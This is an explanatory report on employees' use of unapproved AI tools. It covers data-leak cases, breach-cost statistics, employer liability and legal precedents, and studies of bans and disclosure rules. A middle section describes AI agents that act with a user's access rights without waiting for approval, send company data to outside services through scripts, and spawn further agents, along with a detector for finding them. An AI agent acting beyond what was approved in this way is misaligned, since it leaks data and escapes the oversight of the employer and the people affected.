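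In 2025, the council of the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported that employees had put personal data about residents and colleagues into public AI tools. The extent of the leak was unclear. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the employees' behavior to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

The Dutch regulator had already heard of similar cases. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, reports that in one case someone shared medical data with a chatbot, and in another a telecoms employee entered a file with customers' addresses. The regulator said employees often used chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that reports of such breaches were increasing.

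Chatbot leaks are a small part of all reported breaches. *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts 39,407 notifications in 2025, including 2,428 from cyberattacks. Even 300 chatbot leaks would be less than 1% of the total. But an employer can only report a leak it has noticed, and pasted text is easier to miss than a letter returned from the wrong address. The number of notifications therefore doesn't show how often staff paste personal data into chatbots.

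The third case is different because the person had permission to use the tool. Madhu Gottumukkala became acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in May 2025. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for its staff, so he asked for special access. According to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, Politico reported in January 2026 that he had then uploaded sensitive but unclassified documents to the public version, which set off several automated security warnings and led to an internal review.

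A CISA spokesperson told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited. So he had approval to use ChatGPT, at least for a time, and the dispute is about what he put into it. The case fits the earlier suggestion that senior people have more freedom to choose their tools. It became public through the press, so it isn't evidence that disclosure duties work. Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote to the agency about the uploads, cited the Politico report.

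### IBM's cost figures

Every year IBM, which sells security products, sponsors a study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. A fifth of them said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure.

The most quoted figure from that edition is that heavy shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach. IBM got it by comparing the average breach cost at organisations that used a lot of shadow AI ($4.74 million) with the average at those that used little or none ($4.07 million). The comparison includes breaches of any cause, so a company whose staff all used their own chatbots would count as a heavy user even if it lost its data through a stolen laptop. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about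 $200,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

Neither gap measures how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach, because firms with a lot of it may differ in other ways. For example, a breach might cost a large firm $5.25 million and a smaller firm $3.55 million, whatever AI tools their staff use. Heavy shadow AI might also be more common at large firms, perhaps because their IT departments are slow to approve tools. If 70 of 100 large firms and 30 of 100 smaller firms have heavy shadow AI, the average breach costs $4.74 million at firms with heavy use and $4.06 million at the rest. The $680,000 gap is almost the same as IBM's, although shadow AI adds nothing to the cost of any breach in this example.

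IBM's other results suggest something like this could be happening. Organisations with a high level of supply-chain breaches paid $800,000 more than those with few or none, and those with very complex security systems paid $740,000 more than those with simpler ones. If each factor acted separately, a firm with all three would pay about $2.2 million more than a firm with none. More likely, the same sprawling organisations appear in all three groups. IBM looked at each factor in isolation, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

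IBM says its sample isn't random, so the report has no margins of error, and it believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The costs are partly extrapolated, and the study left out very small and very large breaches. The smallest breach in the 2025 edition involved 2,960 records. The New South Wales leak, which affected 2,031 people, would have been too small to include if each person counted as one record.

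The 2026 edition found much more shadow AI. It covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The shadow AI figures given here for that edition come from *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
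| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Difference between the two averages | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

Nearly half of the shadow AI incidents in the 2026 edition involved lost or compromised data, and more than a fifth of the organisations that had one said they paid a regulatory fine.

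IBM draws a new sample every year, so the rise from 20% to 43% doesn't show that any particular firm got worse. People may also have become more likely to recognise an incident as shadow AI now that the term is common. More auditing probably doesn't explain the rise, since Emerging Europe reports that the share of organisations regularly checking for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. News coverage is inconsistent about what the 43% measures. Cybersecurity Dive calls it a share of security incidents, but the 2025 edition asked whether the organisation had experienced a shadow AI incident.

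All the organisations in both editions had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Shadow AI may be just as common at comparable firms that haven't had one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* covers another Ponemon study, a 2026 report for the security company DTEX. The study found that employee negligence "driven by shadow AI" accounted for 53% of the $19.5 million that the average business lost to insider risks. This finding needs even more caution, because the 53%, or $10.3 million, covers all negligence and mistakes, including ignoring IT warnings and pressing the wrong button. The share that involved AI could be far smaller.

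### Verizon's 45%

Verizon, the American telecoms company, also publishes a yearly breach report, based on data from almost a hundred organisations. The announcement of the 2026 edition, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states that "employee use of unapproved 'shadow AI' tripled to 45%", the same claim that had to be withdrawn from a web page on unsanctioned AI. The report's 45%, up from 15% a year earlier, covers regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". It therefore includes employees who use the company's own assistant every day because a manager insists on it, so a mandate would raise the figure even if everyone used only approved tools.

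The use of non-company accounts is a closer measure of unsanctioned use. Of the people who used AI services on company devices, 67% did so through accounts that didn't belong to the company, a slightly smaller share than the year before. If these shares also apply to regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly used AI through such accounts, up from a little over 10% a year earlier. So unsanctioned use probably rose steeply, even though the 45% doesn't measure it. However, some employers allow personal accounts, and regular users may be more likely than occasional ones to have a company account.

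Verizon also collects records from data loss prevention software, which monitors company devices for sensitive material leaving them. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in these records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. The records included 858,440 events in which data went to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data, and 3.2% of the policy violations involved research or technical documents.

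These figures are better evidence than the surveys because they don't depend on people admitting what they did. But they cover only companies that run such software, and an event means that the software flagged a transfer, not that anyone outside misused the data. Source code's place near the top of the list fits the Samsung case, but it is weak evidence that mandates contributed, even though many of them were aimed at programmers. Programmers took up AI tools early and work with source code all day, so it would probably rank high even if no company had a mandate.

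### Agents that fetch the data themselves

A chatbot in a browser receives only what Ruth gives it, but an agent with her access rights could find the tenders in her email by itself. It could also write a script that sends each new tender to an outside model every morning. Although Ruth decided to use the agent, the script would send a tender that arrived three weeks later without any decision from her. The firm's systems may record all of this under her name.

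Canale and Soulis argue that the "artifacts" agents leave behind, such as scripts, automations and connectors to other software, could make shadow IT grow much faster than before. They argue that three factors together could cause this: making a tool takes almost no effort, agents act with their user's rights without waiting for approval, and some artifacts are themselves agents that can make more.

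They express this as a simple equation. If a firm has X unapproved artifacts this month, next month it will have

(1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρA

where δ is the share that the firm retires or people abandon each month, φ is the share that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new artifacts each of those makes in a month, A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of artifacts each of these employees makes.

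The stock of artifacts grows exponentially when existing artifacts produce new ones (at rate σφ) faster than the firm gets rid of them (at rate δ). If a tenth of the artifacts are agents that each make one new artifact a month, σφ is 10%. With δ at 5%, the stock then grows by 5% a month even if staff make nothing more, and doubles in about 14 months. If the firm raises δ to 15%, and every employee uses an agent and makes one artifact every two months, the stock levels off at 10 artifacts per employee. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, older kinds of shadow IT settle at one per employee.

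The numbers are only illustrations, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ. They also point out that the exponential growth follows from how they built the model, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. The data they cite show only that agents are spreading and taking more actions. In a sample of nearly 10,000 developers' machines, about half had at least one connector that gives agents access to other software. The share of such tools' use that involved changing something, rather than just reading it, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year.

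The argument matters for data leaks even if agents don't copy themselves. With σ at zero and δ still at 5%, the same illustration gives 10 artifacts per employee, because staff can make them so easily. Any artifact that sends company data to an outside service will keep leaking it until somebody finds the artifact.

Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source program that finds AI agents on company Windows computers. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because an ordinary automation script can do the same things, such as contacting a web service and running commands. The program therefore also looks for evidence of which software and service are involved. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's policy and records that the user has acknowledged it, but it doesn't block the agent.

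Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 agents they had built for the test, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and ran everything five times. They also had copies of agents contact a service with no AI in it. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every one of these copies. Agent Detector flagged none of them and caught each agent in most runs, but not every agent in all five. It can't detect some kinds of agent. The test is too small to show how well it would work across thousands of laptops, or whether it is better than commercial products.

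To protect privacy, the program doesn't read the content of anyone's work, so it could show Ruth's firm that she had run an agent, but not which tenders the agent had sent.

Agents are also becoming consumer products. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and in December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. An employee could connect one of these agents to a work mailbox without knowing how to program, which would give an outside company continuing access to their email.

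There seems to be no published evidence on how often people connect these agents to work accounts. The main studies are too old to include them. Verizon's data end in November 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, and the interviews with Australian infrastructure operators, which found no unsanctioned agents, ended in April 2026.

### Leaks and mandates

None of the documented leaks can be traced to a mandate. The New South Wales agency had not authorised ChatGPT, and it didn't mention any pressure to use AI in its account. In Eindhoven the explanation was convenience, and the Dutch regulator described staff acting on their own initiative. At CISA the tool was blocked, and the man in charge asked for an exception. Samsung's uploads came two years before large companies began ordering office staff to use AI.

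These cases are weak evidence that mandates don't cause leaks, because nobody was looking for a connection. Investigators in New South Wales had to establish whose data had leaked and whether anyone else had seen it, and an employer describing its own breach has little reason to mention a deadline it had set. Most of the publicly known cases also involve public bodies, while the best-known mandates are at private technology companies. If an engineer at one of those companies put source code into a personal account to meet an output target, the company would probably handle it internally.

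The statistics don't show whether mandates lead to shadow AI incidents either. These incidents more than doubled over the period covered by the 2026 edition of IBM's study, when mandates were spreading through large companies, but so much else about AI changed in those months that the timing proves little. IBM's published comparisons don't separate organisations that required AI from those that didn't. Akamai, a security company, says AI adoption has become a "structural mandate" and reports that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses their security controls. It seems to use "mandate" to mean general pressure to adopt AI, and it doesn't link the bypassing to any firm's orders to staff.

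Companies that run data loss prevention software already have the records for a better test. They could count flagged transfers to outside AI tools each month and use difference-in-differences to compare teams that have a usage quota or output target with teams that don't have one yet. A rise only in the teams with the requirement would be the first direct evidence that a mandate leads to leaks. The company would have to keep its monitoring unchanged during the test, because firms often tighten security when they roll out AI, and a stricter filter would flag more transfers even if staff behaved as before.

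## Who is answerable when the tool was not approved

When work goes wrong, an employer normally asks who gave the instruction, what the records show, who reviewed the work and who signed it. If someone used an unapproved tool, the employer may get poor answers to all four questions. The best-documented example is a child-protection report in Victoria, Australia. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), traced the report from the worker's account to the courtroom.

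### A report for the Children's Court

OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concerns an employee of Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing who used ChatGPT around September 2023 to draft a report to help a court decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against this child. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care. The mistake did not change what the department or the court decided.

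The worker had no specific instructions about chatbots, but broke several provisions of the department's general policy on acceptable use of technology. The department had discussed the risks of generative AI with managers in May 2023 and left them to tell their teams. It did not issue guidance to all staff until 25 October, after the worker had drafted the report.

The department's logs showed which employees had opened the ChatGPT website, but not what they had typed. The worker admitted using it but denied entering personal information. OVIC therefore decided, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other details. The passages that read like ChatGPT output were full of names, and a person trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. The worker had also typed in clients' names when showing the tool to colleagues.

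A team manager reviewed the report and signed it off with the contradiction still in it. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a departmental lawyer noticed the report's odd language. Colleagues had known for three or four months that the worker used ChatGPT. The sign-off shows that the manager accepted the report, but it is unclear whether the manager also knew about the ChatGPT use.

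It was just as hard to find out how far the practice had spread. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100. They often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from the software or from the unit's own poor practice, and sometimes disagreed. The worker had resigned by then, which limited further questioning.

OVIC held the department responsible. It found that the department had seriously breached its duties to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed to its policies, code of conduct and online training, but OVIC said staff could not be expected to work out from general material whether and how to use a new kind of tool. It ordered the department to tell child-protection staff not to use such tools, to block 15 named tools and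 to look out for new ones until November 2026.

The worker had broken a rule, but the rule was too general to protect the employer. However, the department had not set a target for AI use, and the worker said they used the tool to save time and produce more professional-looking work. OVIC decides whether organisations have complied with privacy law, so its finding doesn't settle how much blame the worker deserved.

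### Business on personal phones

American finance has the closest precedent for large-scale penalties. Brokers and investment advisers must keep certain business communications so that regulators can inspect them. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* lists the main provisions as Rules 17a-4 and 18a-6 under the Securities Exchange Act, for brokers and dealers, and Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Advisers Act. Firms typically complied by requiring staff to use approved channels that kept copies. Many staff also did business over WhatsApp and text on their own phones, which regulators call off-channel communications.

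JPMorgan paid the first of the big fines, $200 million in December 2021, according to the trade news site Finance Magnates. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked the bank for documents in other investigations, the bank had often failed to search its employees' phones. Unapproved messaging was no secret inside the bank, and the managers who were supposed to enforce the policy were doing it too. The SEC then started looking at other firms, and in 2022 alone, 16 of them paid a total of $1.1 billion.

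The firms were penalised for failing to keep the messages and to supervise the people sending them, whether or not the messages contained anything improper. Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines 12 Firms $63.1 Million in New Off‑Channel Communications Settlements* describes the same two failures in a January 2025 round of settlements. One firm in that round had reported itself and paid much less, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*. JPMorgan also had to hire an outside consultant to review its policies on personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke them. Many later settlements had similar terms. Morgan Stanley also penalised its own employees, by up to $1 million each, the Financial Times reported in 2023.

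The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, about $24 million per action. The current Commission regards those cases as a mistake, arguing that they identified no direct harm to investors and misread the law (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Penalties for off-channel messages came to $71 million in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026), and the January round accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. The SEC has nevertheless refused to reopen old settlements for firms that wanted the milder terms given in later ones, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported.

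The rules still apply. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that two record-keeping proposals were on the SEC's agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the test of whether a message concerns a firm's "business as such". By early December there was no sign that the SEC had issued either. According to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026), FINRA, the industry body that polices American brokers, hasn't followed the SEC's change of emphasis. Wingfield's *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era* (2026) warns brokers not to assume that regulators care less about these matters.

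People in the industry disagree about what the fines achieved. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a submission from SIFMA, the main trade association, argues that the settlements showed how hard the rules are to follow. It asks for a narrower duty and for safe harbours that protect firms that take specified steps. The Law360 opinion article *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits the campaign with making firms keep better records.

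The banks' position resembles that of Ruth's employer in some ways. They had a policy, their staff broke it for convenience, and the regulator still held the banks responsible for the missing records. A firm would be in a similarly weak position if it claimed to supervise its other staff while its managers used their own chatbots.

But a text message has a recipient, so if a client hands over a conversation that the bank can't produce, investigators know that the bank's records are incomplete. Ruth's prompts go only to the chatbot's provider, so nobody outside has a reason to notice that her firm lacks them. Her firm sells laboratory equipment and has no general duty to keep every draft. Even for a broker, it is unclear whether a private exchange with a chatbot counts as a business communication under these rules. The banks also had not set a monthly quota of WhatsApp messages, so the messaging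 cases give no guidance on an employer that orders its staff to use AI and then punishes them for choosing the wrong tool.

### What European law asks of an employer

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", organisations or people that use an AI system under their authority for professional purposes. From February 2025, Article 4 required them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, softened this duty, so deployers must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. A firm can meet the new duty without knowing about Ruth's chatbot, since a course on checking AI summaries is useful whichever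 tool she uses.

Article 26 imposes further duties, but only on those who use high-risk systems. They must have competent, trained people with real authority oversee the system, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. The 2026 amendments delayed these duties without changing them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include choosing job applicants, evaluating employees and scoring people's credit.

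Ruth's proposals aren't on that list, but a colleague in personnel could easily use AI for something that is. Suppose he pastes 200 CVs into his own chatbot and asks for the ten best. Under Article 25, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the heavier duties of a company that supplies high-risk systems. It isn't settled whether his employer would bear those duties if it didn't know what he was doing, because lawyers could argue about whether he was using the chatbot under the firm's authority. The firm could not have appointed someone to oversee a tool it didn't know about. The logs would be in his private account and so arguably outside the firm's control, so it might comply with the rule on logs without having any.

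Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues find the same weakness in the rules for critical infrastructure. Those rules assume that an operator knows which systems it runs, that auditors can reconstruct what happened, and that each important decision belongs to an identifiable role. An employee's private chatbot can undermine all three assumptions.

Data-protection law covers many more workplaces. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

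The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the organisation becomes aware of it, so a firm that never learns of a leak cannot miss the deadline. This gives firms some incentive not to look for leaks. But the GDPR also requires suitable security measures, and a regulator can ask why the firm had none that would have prevented or detected the leak. OVIC made essentially this complaint in Victoria, under a different law.

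A company is unlikely to avoid liability just by blaming the employee. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against juris, a German legal database company that had kept sending a customer advertising after he objected. The company argued that someone on its staff had failed to follow instructions, but the court held that a company can't escape liability for damages merely by showing that a person acting under its authority disobeyed instructions. Ruth's firm would have the same difficulty if she pasted patients' details into her chatbot against its rules.

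Employers can ask staff which tools they use, but asking doesn't work well. The Victorian department emailed the nearly 900 employees who had opened the ChatGPT website, about 13% of its workforce, and asked for examples of safe and constructive use. Ten replied. Software can help, though Canale and Soulis found that theirs detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan in three. A firm could therefore take reasonable steps and still not know which tools its staff use.

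### Invented cases and invented references

Where AI use was undisclosed, courts have mostly held the people who signed the document responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, and ChatGPT supplied several that did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He objected that they had not checked the cases and had kept defending them after the other side couldn't find them, but he saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. The limited database access helps explain why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, but it didn't excuse the lawyers or their firm.

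In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added false citations from ChatGPT to two court filings, although the firm's rules required him to get approval before using such a tool. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues who had put their names to the filings without checking them, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not penalise the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions. The department in Victoria had only general policies, which may partly explain why it was held responsible and Butler Snow was not. Another possible reason is that courts discipline lawyers personally, while a privacy regulator deals with organisations.

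Clients hold a consultancy responsible for the work it delivers. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian business delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to the country's employment department. An academic, Chris Rudge, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the team had used a language model. The department had licensed the model, so its use was sanctioned. Nobody caught the model's errors before delivery, much as reviewers at the company with the doubling target passed code from an approved tool without comment.

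| Case | What the rules were | Who bore the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian child-protection report | A general technology policy, which the worker broke | The department; the worker resigned |
| Off-channel messages | Firms required approved channels | The firms, and some employees |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | No ban on ChatGPT at issue | Both lawyers and their firm |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Prior approval needed | Three lawyers but not their firm |
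| Deloitte's report | The client had licensed the tool | The consultancy |

Leaving aside whatever happened privately inside the firms, the person who typed the prompt was never the only one to face consequences. The lawyers' cases are the worrying ones for Ruth's manager, who signs her proposals, because lawyers who signed without checking faced consequences even if they didn't know a colleague had used a chatbot.

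### A broken rule or an impossible target

None of these cases involved an order to use AI. Suppose Ruth's director demands twice as many proposals, the approved assistant still can't read an eighty-page tender, and Ruth uses her own chatbot. The hospital discovers that its tender has gone to an outside company and complains.

The firm would argue that Ruth knew the rule and had other choices. She could have missed the target, asked for an exception or told the director that the assistant didn't work. The rule protects the hospital, which never agreed to give up that protection to help her firm sell more centrifuges. If a demanding target excused a breach, employees could break any data rule whenever they were busy.

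Ruth would reply that she had these choices only in theory. The firm set the target, chose the tool and tied her bonus to the result. It took the extra orders without asking how she had produced so many proposals, and would have kept doing so if nobody had complained.

The dispute depends largely on facts that the firm could establish. If Ruth's colleagues reached the target with the assistant on similar tenders, her excuse is weak. If nobody did, and the director knew, the firm created a situation in which it could expect someone to break the rule. Even then, she wasn't necessarily free to send the tender outside, because the hospital's interest in its own document doesn't depend on how her employer treats her.

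There seems to be no published ruling or dismissal case in which pressure to use AI decided the outcome. The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs comes close, but its complaint is about people on leave. The best precedent, which doesn't involve AI, is the American bank Wells Fargo. It set its branch staff sales targets so high that thousands opened accounts customers hadn't asked for, and it dismissed about 5,300 people over several years. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion and admitted that it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic goals. The pressure eventually counted against the bank, but the penalties did not reinstate the dismissed staff.

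In Britain, Ruth could challenge her dismissal at an employment tribunal, which would ask whether the firm had acted reasonably. Since *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos* (1981), tribunals have been able to consider whether an employer led staff to believe it would overlook the conduct. Her manager's silence might therefore help her more than the size of the target. Many people who use unapproved tools say their managers know, so they could try the same argument.

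The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios bars companies from requiring writers to use AI software. A writer may choose to use it if the company consents and the writer follows the company's policies. The agreement rules out a usage quota, but a studio could still set a deadline so short that a writer feels unable to meet it without a chatbot.

Without an agreement like that, much depends on what the employee put in writing beforehand. If Ruth had sent her director a note about the assistant and the eighty-page tenders, he could hardly claim later that he didn't know. Amazon now asks for similar explanations from engineers whom AI doesn't help. If Ruth had said nothing and used her own chatbot, the firm could reasonably answer that she never gave it the chance to buy a better tool or lower the target.

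## Tests of bans, approved tools and disclosure rules

A firm that discovers a chatbot like Ruth's can ban it, provide a better one, require staff to disclose AI use, or take over the tool itself. Researchers have studied all four responses, but hardly anyone has measured how much staff used outside tools before and after their employer acted.

### A ban inside a model

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) quantifies how little a ban achieves. It describes five levels of control over staff who use personal AI accounts for work. Level 1 is a written ban that is not enforced. Higher levels add as many as seven kinds of security control, such as filters that inspect outgoing data and gateways that block particular websites.

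Most guidelines for managing AI risk assume that the organisation owns the AI. Bello and Hastings therefore assume that a firm can enforce only a quarter of what the guidelines cover when the accounts belong to employees. This leaves a gap of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means full protection and 1 means none. Each kind of control then closes part of it:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

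The gap is 0.47 with three controls, at Level 3, and 0.08 with all seven. A ban has no controls by definition, so the formula leaves the gap at its starting value of 0.77.

Bello and Hastings make clear that they observed no firm and chose most of the values themselves. They also varied the assumed value of 0.25 between 0.15 and 0.40. More controls always meant a smaller gap, but the formula allows no other result. The model assumes that only enforcement matters, so a ban nobody enforces changes nothing. A firm that banned chatbots and also blocked their websites would have one control and a gap of 0.67. Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the model to support their statement that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. They may be right, but the statement needs other evidence.

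### Bans and what people did next

No firm or agency that banned a chatbot seems to have published figures for staff use before and after the ban. Samsung's 2023 ban and the order to block 15 tools in Victoria's child-protection service both lacked such figures. The best measurements of the effects of bans come from outside the workplace.

Some communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, banned AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) ran answers through detection software and counted those rated more than 90% likely to be AI-written. Communities with and without a ban had similar shares of such answers beforehand, but afterwards the share was lower in communities with a ban. So a ban can reduce use where the result is public and other members can object to it. But the software would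 miss a well-edited answer, and some people who hide their AI use at work are proud of how well they edit.

National restrictions look much weaker. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found more ChatGPT use in scientific preprints from countries where it was prohibited. The researchers had ChatGPT polish preprint abstracts, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and applied it to other preprints by country. The result is good evidence that people got around the restrictions. It is weak evidence that the restrictions made them more eager to use ChatGPT, because scientists who write English as a second language have more reason to polish an abstract, and China, where the state also restricts access, has many of them. When Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in 2023, more Italians began using VPNs and the Tor network, which can hide where a connection comes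 from.

The workplace evidence is a handful of interviews. Eight of the blind and low-vision professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* worked for companies that disallowed generative AI, and five of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants kept it off their work computers and used a personal laptop. These professionals relied on the tools to keep up with sighted colleagues, so they had more to lose from a ban than most workers, and the general rate of secret use is probably lower than five in eight.

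Surveys about intentions suggest that a ban would still deter many people from using AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an American liberal arts college, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI if they could use it freely, against 13.3% under a ban. Each student answered for every policy, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. Another survey, which gave each respondent only one policy at random, found that a ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women. Students may behave differently from employees, and people who say they would obey a rule may not do so. From the evidence as a whole, I still think a ban in an office would probably reduce the number of users and make the remaining ones harder to detect.

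Workers may break a ban without knowing it if its wording is unclear. Hwang and colleagues found that some clients' "no AI" policies still allowed AI for administrative work or drafting, and that freelancers tended to read such policies as more permissive than the clients intended.

### Whether company accounts replace private ones

Firms often buy an AI tool partly to draw staff away from their personal AI accounts. To test whether this works, a study must measure use of both the company tool and the personal accounts, but the large studies measure only one.

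*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. All of the researchers worked for OpenAI, some as contractors. The number of tokens the product generated for customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that already had it at the start. The records leave out personal accounts, so the growth could be new work or work that employees moved from those accounts. OpenAI runs both kinds of account, so it is one of the few organisations that could in principle find out, though linking an employee's personal account to an employer would raise privacy problems.

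In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen workers. More than 90% of them tried it within six months. After that, the average worker used it in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest use and 6.3% at the firm with the lowest, so a licence doesn't guarantee use. These figures cover only Copilot, so workers who didn't use it may have been using another chatbot or none.

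Public-interest employers have the same gap in their evidence. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes an academic children's hospital that launched its own chatbot in November 2023, after consumer tools had spread quickly, so that staff could work with patient data securely. The new chatbot's usage records can show who adopted it, but not who stopped pasting notes into consumer tools.

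The remaining evidence comes from companies that sell security or advice. In Gartner's survey, 88% of staff with a company tool also used personal ones, but the survey has no figures from before they had the company tool. Verizon, which sells security services, has figures for two years, over which regular use of non-company accounts probably rose steeply. Company accounts may have slowed that rise, but nobody can say by how much without data from similar firms that bought none.

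Having an approved tool probably matters less than having one that suits the work. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that staff at the Australian infrastructure operators looked for "their own solution" when approved tools couldn't handle their data, some of which was in databases from the 1980s. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users whose employers supplied a company version without encouraging its use reported smaller benefits than users whose employers encouraged it. They suggest that some employers introduce these tools mainly to prevent misuse. Tools introduced for that reason may be too restricted to appeal to staff.

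### Telling the manager

Disclosure rules are meant to show managers how work was done, and one experiment tested how managers react. For *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) enrolled 130 mid-level managers in legal, audit and advisory roles at a major consulting firm during training sessions on generative AI. Two master's students, hired to act as junior analysts, wrote four research briefs for invented clients without AI, then reworked each one with ChatGPT.

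The researchers split the managers at random between two classrooms and asked them to rate both versions of one or two briefs. The survey in one room stated which version involved ChatGPT. Ninety-two managers finished, 43 of them in that room.

| What managers thought | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT version involved ChatGPT | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| The version without ChatGPT involved it | 73.5% | 44.2% |
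| Quality of the ChatGPT version compared with the other, on a seven-point scale | 0.39 higher | 0.17 higher (could be chance) |
| Hours that the ChatGPT version took compared with the other | 8% more (could be chance) | 27% fewer |

Managers who weren't told whether the students had used ChatGPT could not tell the difference, and suspected it in about three-quarters of cases either way. Even among managers who were told the truth, 44% believed that the students had used ChatGPT on the version written without it, so honest staff can remain under suspicion.

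The fall in credited hours is the best-supported effect on the analysts. It is also unfair to them, because the students spent longer on the ChatGPT version, which they made by doing more work on the finished brief. Yang and colleagues also conclude that disclosure eliminated the gain in quality ratings, but this is less certain because the difference between 0.39 and 0.17 could be due to chance.

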